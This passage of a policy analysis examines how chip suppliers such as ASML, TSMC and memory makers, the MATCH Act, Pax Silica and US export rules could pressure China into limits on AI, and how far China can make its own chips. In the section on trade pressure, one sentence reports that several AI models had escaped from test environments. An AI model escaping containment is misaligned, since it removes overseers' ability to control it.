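| Netherlands | ASML | Parts and engineers for machines already in China | Over months, as machines break down |
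| Taiwan | TSMC | Processors and packaging | After a few months, roughly the time it takes to make a chip |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | High-bandwidth memory | When stockpiles run out |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon | New tools and their servicing | As for ASML |
| Japan | Chemical companies | Light-sensitive coatings for printing chips | Within months, because the coatings spoil |
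| United States | Micron, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Memory, tools and servicing | As for the other memory makers and toolmakers |

Governments have already used some of this leverage. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in late 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and limited which advanced AI processors TSMC could make for Chinese customers. The largest remaining gap is in deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, an older technology that can still print fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes each layer several times. According to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which argues for tighter controls, China has imported hundreds of these machines from the Netherlands, and they need constant servicing by ASML.

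A ban on servicing would therefore affect existing factories. If 2% of the machines failed permanently each month without ASML's help, 78% would still work after one year and 62% after two. At 5% a month, 54% would still work after one year and 29% after two. Nobody has published a reliable failure rate, and Chinese engineers could slow the decline by taking parts from broken machines. Beijing could also reserve the remaining machines for AI chips, so that phone and car makers would face shortages first.

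The coalition would have some protection against defectors, because a leading AI chip needs every one of these inputs. If ASML and each of the three memory makers had a 90% chance of keeping to a blockade, the memory blockade would have a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of holding, since any one of the three could supply China. But China needs both lithography and memory, and the chance that both blockades fail is 0.1 × 0.27, or less than 3%. This calculation overstates the coalition's protection because it assumes that each company decides independently. A dispute with Washington could weaken several blockades at once, and Chinese companies are trying to make all of these inputs themselves.

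### A coalition with China

The MIRI draft sets severe terms for countries that stay out, which MIRI explains in an essay on partial adoption:

| Rule | What it means for a non-member | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Export and production controls | No AI chips and no tools for making them | I, V–VII |
| Monitoring of members' clusters | No secret use of members' chips over the internet | V–VII |
| Ban on assistance | Members' citizens and companies may not fund, host, teach or equip banned research there | VIII |
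| Protective actions | Sanctions, then cyber operations, then seizure or disabling of hardware, if it moves towards superintelligence | XI–XII |

A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralise its own AI clusters, and would face the same protective actions afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. MIRI also proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that companies outside the coalition could not profit from lax rules. Members could use the coalition's clusters for approved work, and rich members would pay part of poorer members' costs.

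MIRI argues that a halt on these terms can work without worldwide adoption, because outsiders could not buy replacements as their chips wore out and became obsolete. Koopmanschap and Barten support part of this argument. They think a factory for leading AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for some years.

MIRI compares the treatment of non-members to the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. North Korea is an awkward example because it built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, and MIRI says a single AI project could be enough to cause human extinction. The stronger argument is that chips are harder to make than nuclear weapons. North Korea could mine and enrich its own uranium, but a small country could not soon replicate the capabilities of ASML, TSMC and their suppliers.

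The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which hold the chokepoints, have their own reason to hesitate. The draft would require them to police their most valuable companies, while the Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to add states with "specific leverage over AI development", which could include these suppliers. The Dutch and South Korean governments would probably want a seat before letting inspectors in. Beijing would likely oppose giving one to Taiwan.

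### Why China is a much harder target

MIRI's argument about non-members doesn't carry over to a coalition against China, because it assumes that China, the United States and their close allies are all members. In that case, MIRI says, it would be "virtually impossible" for an outside country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. China already makes its own AI chips. It also owns many, and MIRI calls it vital to include countries that already own very large numbers of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure that attributes about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China.

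Even a perfect blockade would take a long time to reduce what China could train. Suppose China had a million chips, could not get more, and lost 10% of them each year. After four years it would have about 656,000. But if the FLOP needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, each remaining chip would do the work of 81 chips at the start. China could then train a model as capable as 53 million chips could have trained when the blockade began. The MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips to slow these efficiency gains, but a coalition against China would have no inspectors in Chinese laboratories. MIRI thinks outsiders would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but it is describing "a compute-poor rogue state" rather than a country with a million chips.

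China could also sell chips to other countries that the coalition wanted to exclude. Huawei has only a small share of the world market today, but buyers of its chips would not have to promise to cap training.

Two other plans differ in how much they depend on governments' agreement. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Building the Pause Button* combines export controls and production caps with tracking of new chips and offline licensing, in which a chip's built-in software stops it from working without a valid licence. Most of these measures take effect before the chips leave the factory, so suppliers could apply them against China. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, relies more on governments that have already agreed. It includes inspectors, a register of chips, approval before training and kill switches, but Koopmanschap and Barten list no export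 controls or production caps in it. If China refused to sign, *A Narrow Path* would need to adopt another plan's means of pressure.

### Pax Silica and the allied export rules

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a supplier coalition today. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The Netherlands joined in June. The European Commission signed for the EU the same week, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Taiwan has only guest status according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) does not list it as a member.

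Members of Pax Silica take on very few obligations. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, governments promise to cooperate on investment, infrastructure and supply chains, and to keep sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". The text names no adversary and sets no export rule, deadline or penalty. It also sets no limit on AI, and its signatories want to build more data centres. *Pax Silica*, a paper by the think tank CEPA, calls the commitments vague and the criteria for joining unclear.

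The Elcano Royal Institute reads Pax Silica as a political signal and thinks Washington's underlying aim is a "moving gap", in which the United States lets China buy older chips, uses the revenue to develop the next generation, and keeps China about 18 months behind. Beijing already suspects that chip limits are meant to keep China second, and if Elcano is right, Pax Silica is meant to do that.

Export controls bind companies through national rules. The United States tightened its rules in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023 by requiring licences to export some of their advanced chipmaking tools. The American rules remained stricter, so allied companies could still sell and service equipment that their American competitors could not. Congress is trying to close this gap with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act.

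According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the bill would have the Commerce Department list chokepoint equipment that adversaries can't make, including DUV immersion machines. It would then ban selling or servicing that equipment anywhere in a country of concern. It would also cut off all foreign equipment and technical support to every factory run by five Chinese chip companies, including Huawei and SMIC.

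Allies would get 150 days to match these rules. If they failed, Washington would claim authority over their companies' machines on the grounds that they contain or depend on American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* A company that defied the ban could be fined, have its assets seized or lose its American suppliers. These penalties would seriously threaten ASML and Tokyo Electron. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists Nikon and Canon as targets too.

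In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders agreed to attach it and two bills on chip sales to the annual defence bill, and that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Faisal adds that negotiators had softened the ban on servicing, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. But Darroch (2026), writing on 7 December in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, still described an outright ban and expected Congress to vote later in the month. If the final law allows servicing with permission, a president could offer that permission in exchange for something else.

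Neither Pax Silica nor the MATCH Act is meant to prevent superintelligence. The bill's sponsors argue that it would slow China's military modernisation and put American toolmakers on equal terms with foreign ones. The American Action Forum recommends treating export controls as a way to preserve an American lead and slow China rather than stop it. A coalition that wanted to prevent superintelligence would have to ration chips to American companies too. The MATCH Act could still indirectly help with a slowdown by lengthening the American lead, which is why Amodei backs it.

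### Sales to China and pressure on allies

Every supplier loses money by refusing Chinese customers. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, and Darroch reports that JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because of the MATCH Act. Some companies will be tempted to cheat. In the 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, although both countries belonged to CoCom, the Western system of Cold War export controls.

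Supporters of the MATCH Act reply that uneven rules make this temptation worse, because a company that holds back loses the order to a competitor. They argue that a common rule would remove that reason to sell. The JP Morgan forecast suggests that ASML could survive losing much of its Chinese business, particularly while demand for AI chips is high elsewhere.

That reply is weaker for a coalition that limits AI itself. Production caps would reduce orders from American customers as well as Chinese ones, so TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML could lose far more than their sales to China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Governments would have to either fear superintelligence enough to accept those costs or pay the companies to stop expanding.

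Dutch politicians object to the MATCH Act mainly because Washington would be deciding for them. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was working with Germany, France and the European Commission against the bill. If it passed, the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce it and would discuss possible countermeasures with the EU, according to a report in the state-run *Global Times* that cites Reuters (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). Beijing has an obvious interest in publicising this dispute. In July, it had already denounced the plan to add the chip bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

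The Netherlands signed the Pax Silica declaration while lobbying against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Darroch explains that the Dutch government hoped joining would persuade Congress that more restrictions on ASML were unnecessary. The government therefore signed a vague declaration partly to avoid a binding rule.

Washington used to adopt stricter export controls first and give the Netherlands and Japan time to follow, but ChinaTalk describes the view in Congress that this approach has failed and the two countries have had long enough. A deadline may well produce matching export rules, because ASML can't easily do without American parts. But a limit on superintelligence would require much more from the Dutch than an export ban. They would have to admit inspectors and help track chips through the supply chain for decades,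 and a resentful government could do both slowly and badly.

### Taiwan's exposure

TSMC's most important factories are within range of Chinese missiles. If China can buy AI chips from Taiwan, it would lose that supply by attacking. Blocking those sales removes part of this deterrent, although an attack would still cut China off from the many other chips it buys there. Beijing could also decide to destroy TSMC rather than let American companies build superintelligence with TSMC's chips, especially once China could make adequate chips at home.

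A defender of the blockade can answer that such an attack would still be a terrible choice for Beijing. China would risk war with the United States, and even if the factories survived, it could do little with them without foreign machines, parts and chemicals. TSMC is also building factories in Arizona, which will gradually reduce the share of its production that China could destroy in one place. But until those factories can replace most of Taiwan's output, the coalition will depend most on the member that China can most easily attack.

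A coalition that included China would ease this problem. Chinese companies could buy TSMC's chips, and Chinese officials would have some assurance that Americans weren't using them for a secret project. But Taiwan would have to let two larger powers decide how many chips its most valuable company could make.

### The incentive to build without foreign suppliers

ASML warns that a blockade would speed up China's development of its own tools, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. The Dutch parliament similarly told the US Congress in a letter that the curbs could undermine the technological advantage Washington wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Both have an interest in ASML's sales, but export controls have had a similar effect before. In 2019 Japan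 tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chipmaking materials. The South Korean government responded by funding domestic production, and South Korean companies bought much less Japanese hydrogen fluoride, a gas used to etch and clean chips. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

The best reply is that China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before the MATCH Act existed, and it would continue if Congress dropped the bill. New controls therefore add only a little to China's motivation, but they could take away machines and servicing that its factories need now. Lithography is also much harder to copy than hydrogen fluoride. According to MIRI, China has been slow to replace each step in the supply chain because the hardware is so complex.

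This is a good defence of a blockade that only has to last a few years. The American Action Forum points out that CoCom delayed the Soviet Union's technological development but did not stop it from acquiring the technology. A halt might have to last decades, and a coalition against China would probably become steadily less effective over that time.

Suppliers could still use those few years to press China to join them, but they would have to act while China still needed their machines and offer it something better than permanent blacklisting. The obvious offer is membership on terms like those in the MIRI draft, which would also bind American companies. No government has yet made that offer through Pax Silica, and the MATCH Act would cut China off without asking it to limit AI.

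## Export controls as a bargaining tool

The United States could offer China chips in exchange for limits on AI without waiting for a coalition, because it controls exports of Nvidia's chips. But it has changed its policy on selling them to China several times since 2022, which gives Beijing reason to doubt American threats and promises.

### What export leverage requires

A government that wants to change another country's policy through exports needs four things to be true:

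1. The other country wants the goods.
2. It cannot soon replace them.
3. It believes that the seller will withhold them if it refuses.
4. It believes that the seller will supply them if it agrees.

Suppose that access to American chips is worth V to China, after allowing for whatever China could make or buy elsewhere, and that accepting limits on AI costs it C. Let w be the probability, in Beijing's eyes, that Washington withholds the chips after a refusal, and f the probability that the chips flow after an agreement. Agreeing is worth f × V − C, and refusing is worth (1 − w) × V. China should therefore agree when

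(f + w − 1) × V > C

If Beijing puts both probabilities at 90%, the offer can win concessions worth up to 80% of V. That limit falls to 40% of V if both are 70%, and to zero if both are 50%, however badly China wants the chips. A seller has no leverage if it would never sell (w = 1, f = 0) or would always sell (w = 0, f = 1).

The United States could have bargained with its chip controls at the 2024 Geneva talks. They were already more than 18 months old, but the Biden administration wasn't offering to lift them. An opinion column in Townhall argues instead that the talks produced nothing because the United States had no leverage then, and that it has some now.

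Chinese companies want the chips. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), by late October the price of a server with eight Nvidia H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow. If McGuire is right that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms, it can't soon replace all these chips with its own.

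The Chinese government, which would have to sign any agreement, is much less keen than the companies. In July, officials reportedly told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should preferably run finished models on Chinese processors. V is therefore lower for Beijing than the prices suggest.

### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped American companies from selling China the chips most useful for AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) cites Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, who traces the decision to a conclusion in the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips to comply with the limits. Washington tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia then designed a slower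 chip, the H20.

The Trump administration has been less consistent. In April 2025 it required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, which in practice stopped sales to China. That summer it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell to China if they gave the US government 15% of the revenue. Trump had first asked for 20%, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). At the end of August, the government had still not put the deal into a regulation (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia thought it might ship H20s worth $2 billion to $5 billion in the next quarter if politics allowed, but it sold only about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift's summary of its results. By then Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about suspected backdoors and discouraged companies from buying the chip.

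In December 2025 Trump approved sales to China of the H200, which is as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The US government would consider each application separately, take 25% of the price and limit the volume to half of what American customers bought.

Washington did not ask China to limit its AI in any of these decisions. It got revenue and, perhaps, a calmer trade relationship. Beijing could reasonably conclude that it may get American chips without accepting limits, and that Washington may later cut off access again. The first conclusion lowers w and the second lowers f.

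### What China has received

According to Brookings, no H200s had reached China under the new policy by February 2026. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found little change in July, although Washington had licensed more buyers. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the first deliveries came in August, when Beijing began granting import licences case by case. The numbers below come from news reports, which rely partly on anonymous sources.

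| Stage | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| American licences | Ten named or unnamed buyers by May, with up to 100,000 chips each |
| Chinese import approvals expected in July | Possibly fewer than 200,000 in total |
| Deliveries to the mainland by early November | About 10,000 each for several large internet companies |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |

The Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 H200s would make a real difference to Chinese developers. It equals more than half of the 1.1 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China. At 40% utilisation, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 24 days.

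The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In August, Nvidia told investors that it assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres in the next quarter. It then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At roughly $31,000 a chip, the price Scher and colleagues use for an H100, that would buy about 77,000 chips. Either the reported figure is too high, or most of the chips reached Hong Kong at other times or by other routes.

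On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. It gave no reason. By then Beijing had spent months limiting imports of chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. A threat to withhold H200s will not worry Chinese leaders much while they are turning away most of these chips, though they might worry about losing the smaller number they want for training.

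### The rule of November 2026

The newest American rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres because they cannot import them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the site will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

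Compute counts as significant above a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by its numerical precision. An H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would reach the MIRI draft's training cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, but would need more than 50 years for a run like Grok 4's. The rule therefore hinders frontier training, but Chinese customers could still rent enough compute without a licence to exceed the MIRI cap.

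The rule also requires licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Chinese chip designers will find it harder to use foreign factories. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule formally removes most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that Trump officials stopped enforcing in May 2025.

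The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule (BIS 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped lead September's AI talks with China, so the Treasury is now involved in both the controls and the negotiations. That would make a bargain easier to organise. But BIS presented the rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions, and did not offer to relax it if China limited AI. The rule gives Beijing more reason to believe that Washington will withhold compute, but not that it would restore access under an agreement.

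### Rare earths and other minerals

China can also restrict exports. It mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines over 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Some go into powerful magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, and the United States cannot quickly replace Chinese refineries.

In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. In October it added five more and claimed authority over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with foreign products that contain American chip technology. The expanded controls also covered some battery technology and industrial diamonds.

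Later that month, Trump and Xi made a deal in South Korea. China suspended the October controls, and the United States suspended its "affiliates rule", which extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes this as a freeze for a freeze. The deal also covered soybeans, so minerals may not have been the only reason for Washington's concession. Still, China's use of its controls is the clearest recent case of export leverage working. Beijing held back minerals that American manufacturers needed, and Washington suspended a technology control within weeks.

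The truce is now close to expiring. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension of the October controls was due to lapse, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate suspension of curbs on selling gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States lasts until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The pause never covered the licensing system from April 2025, so Beijing could slow deliveries of dysprosium or terbium without announcing a new restriction.

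*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They will probably have to discuss minerals, tariffs and chips together. American negotiators who want to trade chips for AI limits would then compete with colleagues who want to trade them for magnets.

China's leverage will also weaken if foreign mines and refineries replace its supplies of rare earths. But these facilities take years to build, and until then China's control of the supply means that the United States would suffer more from carrying out any threat.

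### Throttling trade to obtain a mutual slowdown

Goldstein and Salib want to use trade pressure specifically to get an agreement on AI. They made their proposal in October 2026, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development and several AI models had escaped from test environments. Washington would seek a deal in which both countries slow AI development, and would be ready to throttle trade with China if Beijing refused. Goldstein and Salib had already argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that collaboration was the rational American response to Chinese advances.

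Restricting ordinary trade has an advantage over withholding AI chips. If China agreed to slow its AI development, the United States could resume buying Chinese furniture and electronics without giving China more compute that it could use to break the agreement. Beijing might therefore find a promise to restore trade easier to believe than a promise to resume chip sales.

A government making this threat would have to choose which goods to restrict. Restricting only AI chips would achieve little while Beijing blocks most H200 imports. Broader restrictions would hurt Chinese exporters more, but they would also raise prices for Americans and make China more likely to restrict rare earth exports.

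The speed of the cuts matters too. If Washington reduced imports of some goods by 10% every quarter, they would be down by about 34% after a year. American companies would have time to find other suppliers, but Chinese exporters would also have time to send goods through third countries. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes how supply chains rerouted around earlier American tariffs. A sudden cut would leave less time for rerouting but do more damage to both economies.

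The restrictions would also need a clear end point. If Washington lifted them as soon as China signed, Beijing could then delay inspections. If it waited until inspectors had counted every chip, China would remain under restrictions for months after agreeing. Washington could instead restore some trade when China declared its large clusters and the rest once inspectors had checked them. China could reserve the right to restrict rare earths if American companies broke their side of the agreement. Although this leverage makes a deal harder to impose on China, it could help keep a mutual one in place.

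The tariff war of 2025 is a discouraging precedent. In April the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%. On 12 May, after two days of talks in Geneva, they agreed to a 90-day pause that left the American rate at 30% and the Chinese rate at 10%, according to FDD's *'Neither Side Wanted a Decoupling'* (2025). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said neither delegation wanted to decouple the two economies. Washington later extended the pause, and ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* warned that this policy was losing credibility as leverage.

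Goldstein and Salib could reply that a president would tolerate more economic pain to prevent a catastrophe than to reduce a trade deficit. That is plausible, but only if the president believes the danger is real, and Trump has so far rejected calls to slow down. As long as he doesn't want mutual pacing, Beijing has little reason to fear a trade war over it.

### Maximum pressure or looser controls

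McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, wants to keep export controls out of the negotiations. American officials would discuss only AI safety with China, while the United States closed every loophole through which Chinese companies get American compute. McGuire considers two alternatives and thinks both are gambles. The United States could loosen controls and hope that China behaves well, or it could wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing.

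McGuire estimates that this "maximum pressure" could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on their own in return for modest limits on America's. They would also be more likely to comply, because better American AI would make it easier to catch them cheating.

Under this plan, China would gain some American restraint but no chips. An agreement that left China as much as two years behind would closely resemble the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. Beijing might well respond by spending more on its own chips or cutting off rare earth exports.

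McGuire's own historical example also partly supports the opposite view. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, soon after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both. At the time, the United States was well ahead in long-range nuclear weapons, but its lead did not persuade Moscow to limit them. The Soviet Union spent the next decade catching up, and the two sides first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when they were roughly level.

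In February 2026, Brookings reached the opposite conclusion from McGuire. It applied a test from Tal Feldman and former National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan, who argue that chip policy should depend on whether AI is heading towards superintelligence or a plateau. If superintelligence is close, a few years' delay could decide who gets it first, so tight controls may be justified. Brookings thought that AI had plateaued, and that the controls therefore mostly deprived American companies of customers and left the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers.

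That premise is out of date. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds judge that AI able to build its successors without human help is not yet possible "but may be nearing". By Brookings' test, the case for tight controls is now much stronger. Some supporters of chip sales also argue that China's dependence on American chips would give Washington leverage later. Beijing seems to have noticed this, since it has been limiting imports to avoid that dependence.

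Rhodium Group modelled how the American lead would change under each policy. In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers. In the enforcement scenario, it blocks smuggling and unapproved remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

| American compute divided by Chinese compute | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
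|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional scenario | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforcement scenario | 12 | 17 | 5 |

These figures roughly indicate how much Washington has to trade. If the American stock were the same in both scenarios, moving from enforcement to the transactional policy would give China about 3.4 times as much compute in 2030 if its own production grew slowly, and about 1.7 times as much if it grew quickly. American compute is therefore worth most to China when its own chip industry does badly, but that is also when the United States would lose most of its lead by supplying it.

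Rhodium Group expects Washington to end up between the two scenarios, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation. An inconsistent policy may be worse for bargaining than either scenario. China could get some American compute without making concessions and would still have good reason to doubt that an agreement would bring it more.

### Why the same controls cannot do both jobs

People who want the United States to slow down, such as Amodei, often also want tighter export controls, so that China slows down even if it never agrees to. But controls that Washington means to keep whatever China does give China no reason to agree. If Washington trades them away, it loses the lead that was supposed to protect it if the deal failed. It also loses a way of punishing China for cheating, because it can't take back chips that Chinese companies already own. Congress could make the controls harder to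 lift. If the annual defence bill bans sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, a president could not reliably promise those chips to Beijing in a later negotiation.

Washington could reduce the problem by delivering chips in instalments. Suppose it promised China 200,000 chips a year for five years. If China broke the agreement after one year, it would lose the remaining 800,000. After four years it would lose only 200,000, so the incentive to comply would shrink as the deal went on. Since AI chips become outdated within a few years, Washington could renew the incentive by continuing to sell replacements, but only if China still couldn't make good ones itself.

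The MIRI draft would instead ease chip sales to members while letting the United States keep blocking sales of chipmaking equipment. This probably preserves as much American leverage as any deal that includes chip sales could. However, it withholds the equipment that a government seeking independence from American suppliers would value most.

Renting compute to Chinese companies would give Washington more control than selling them chips, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer the same day. The licences in the November rule could be the basis for this, with Chinese companies allowed to rent more as long as inspectors confirm that China is keeping to a training cap. Beijing would have to trust American companies not to spy on its developers' work or cut off their access for unrelated reasons. Chinese companies already accept some of that risk when they rent American chips abroad, but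 the Chinese government limits imports of H200s to avoid dependence, so it would be reluctant to let its best developers rely on rented chips.

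## How far China can replace imported chips

Beijing limits imports of Nvidia's chips partly because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese ones. Whether Chinese chips are an adequate replacement depends on what they are needed for. China's share of the world's computing power affects how much it wants foreign chips, and therefore what other governments can demand in return for them. The total computing power of the chips it makes determines whether it could break a training cap without imports. A country that produces 4% as much computing power as its rival may badly want more and still have more than enough for a forbidden training run.

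### From design to finished chip

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* rates one version of the 950 higher, between the H100 and the H200. But the speed Huawei advertises is for four-bit numbers, which the H100 doesn't handle natively. At that precision, Nvidia's current B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950.

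Huawei can't make enough of even these. It recently raised the price of one version by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Other Chinese designers supply less. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that JP Morgan expected Cambricon, one of the largest, to get 300,000 to 350,000 chips in 2026.

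SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes the processors. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's next generation of chips. SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of chips that work, but Huawei's designs suggest that it is low. Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C, had two pieces of silicon, called dies, of about 665 square millimetres each. The 950 has two of about 400. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. If defects scatter evenly across the silicon,

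yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

A smaller share of chips work as die size increases. Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip, assuming a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, and 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies.

Even a yield of 35% would not limit Huawei's chip output today. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC will be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of the 950's size. At a 35% yield, 1.5 million chips with two dies each would therefore take roughly 60,000 wafers, or one month of SMIC's forecast 2026 capacity. Phone processors need some of the remaining capacity, but still leave a wide margin.

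High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on China's ability to replace imported chips. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has been slow to produce a substitute. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed CXMT's delays to technical barriers and to official pressure to use domestic suppliers. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM in its chips.

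Huawei has responded by splitting the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory, which suits processing a user's prompt, while the 950DT uses HBM. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production, with the last column calculated from its performance ratings.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
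| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only about 500,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents have Chinese memory, and only 120,000 have Chinese HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. According to Downing's report, some of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may also be delayed until 2027 or contain memory from elsewhere.

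Packaging is a relative strength for China. Its firms have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and it can still import most of the tools for hybrid bonding, which joins two layers of silicon directly through copper pads. Huawei plans to use hybrid bonding to stack one layer of processor on another, fitting more transistors into the same area without better lithography. It is starting with phones and does not expect a stacked Ascend chip until 2030. Stacking lowers yield, because a two-layer stack works only if both dies do. At the defect density above, about half of the stacked phone chips would work, but only around 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. HBM is also a stack, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* warns that assembly may limit its supply even if CXMT makes enough good memory dies.

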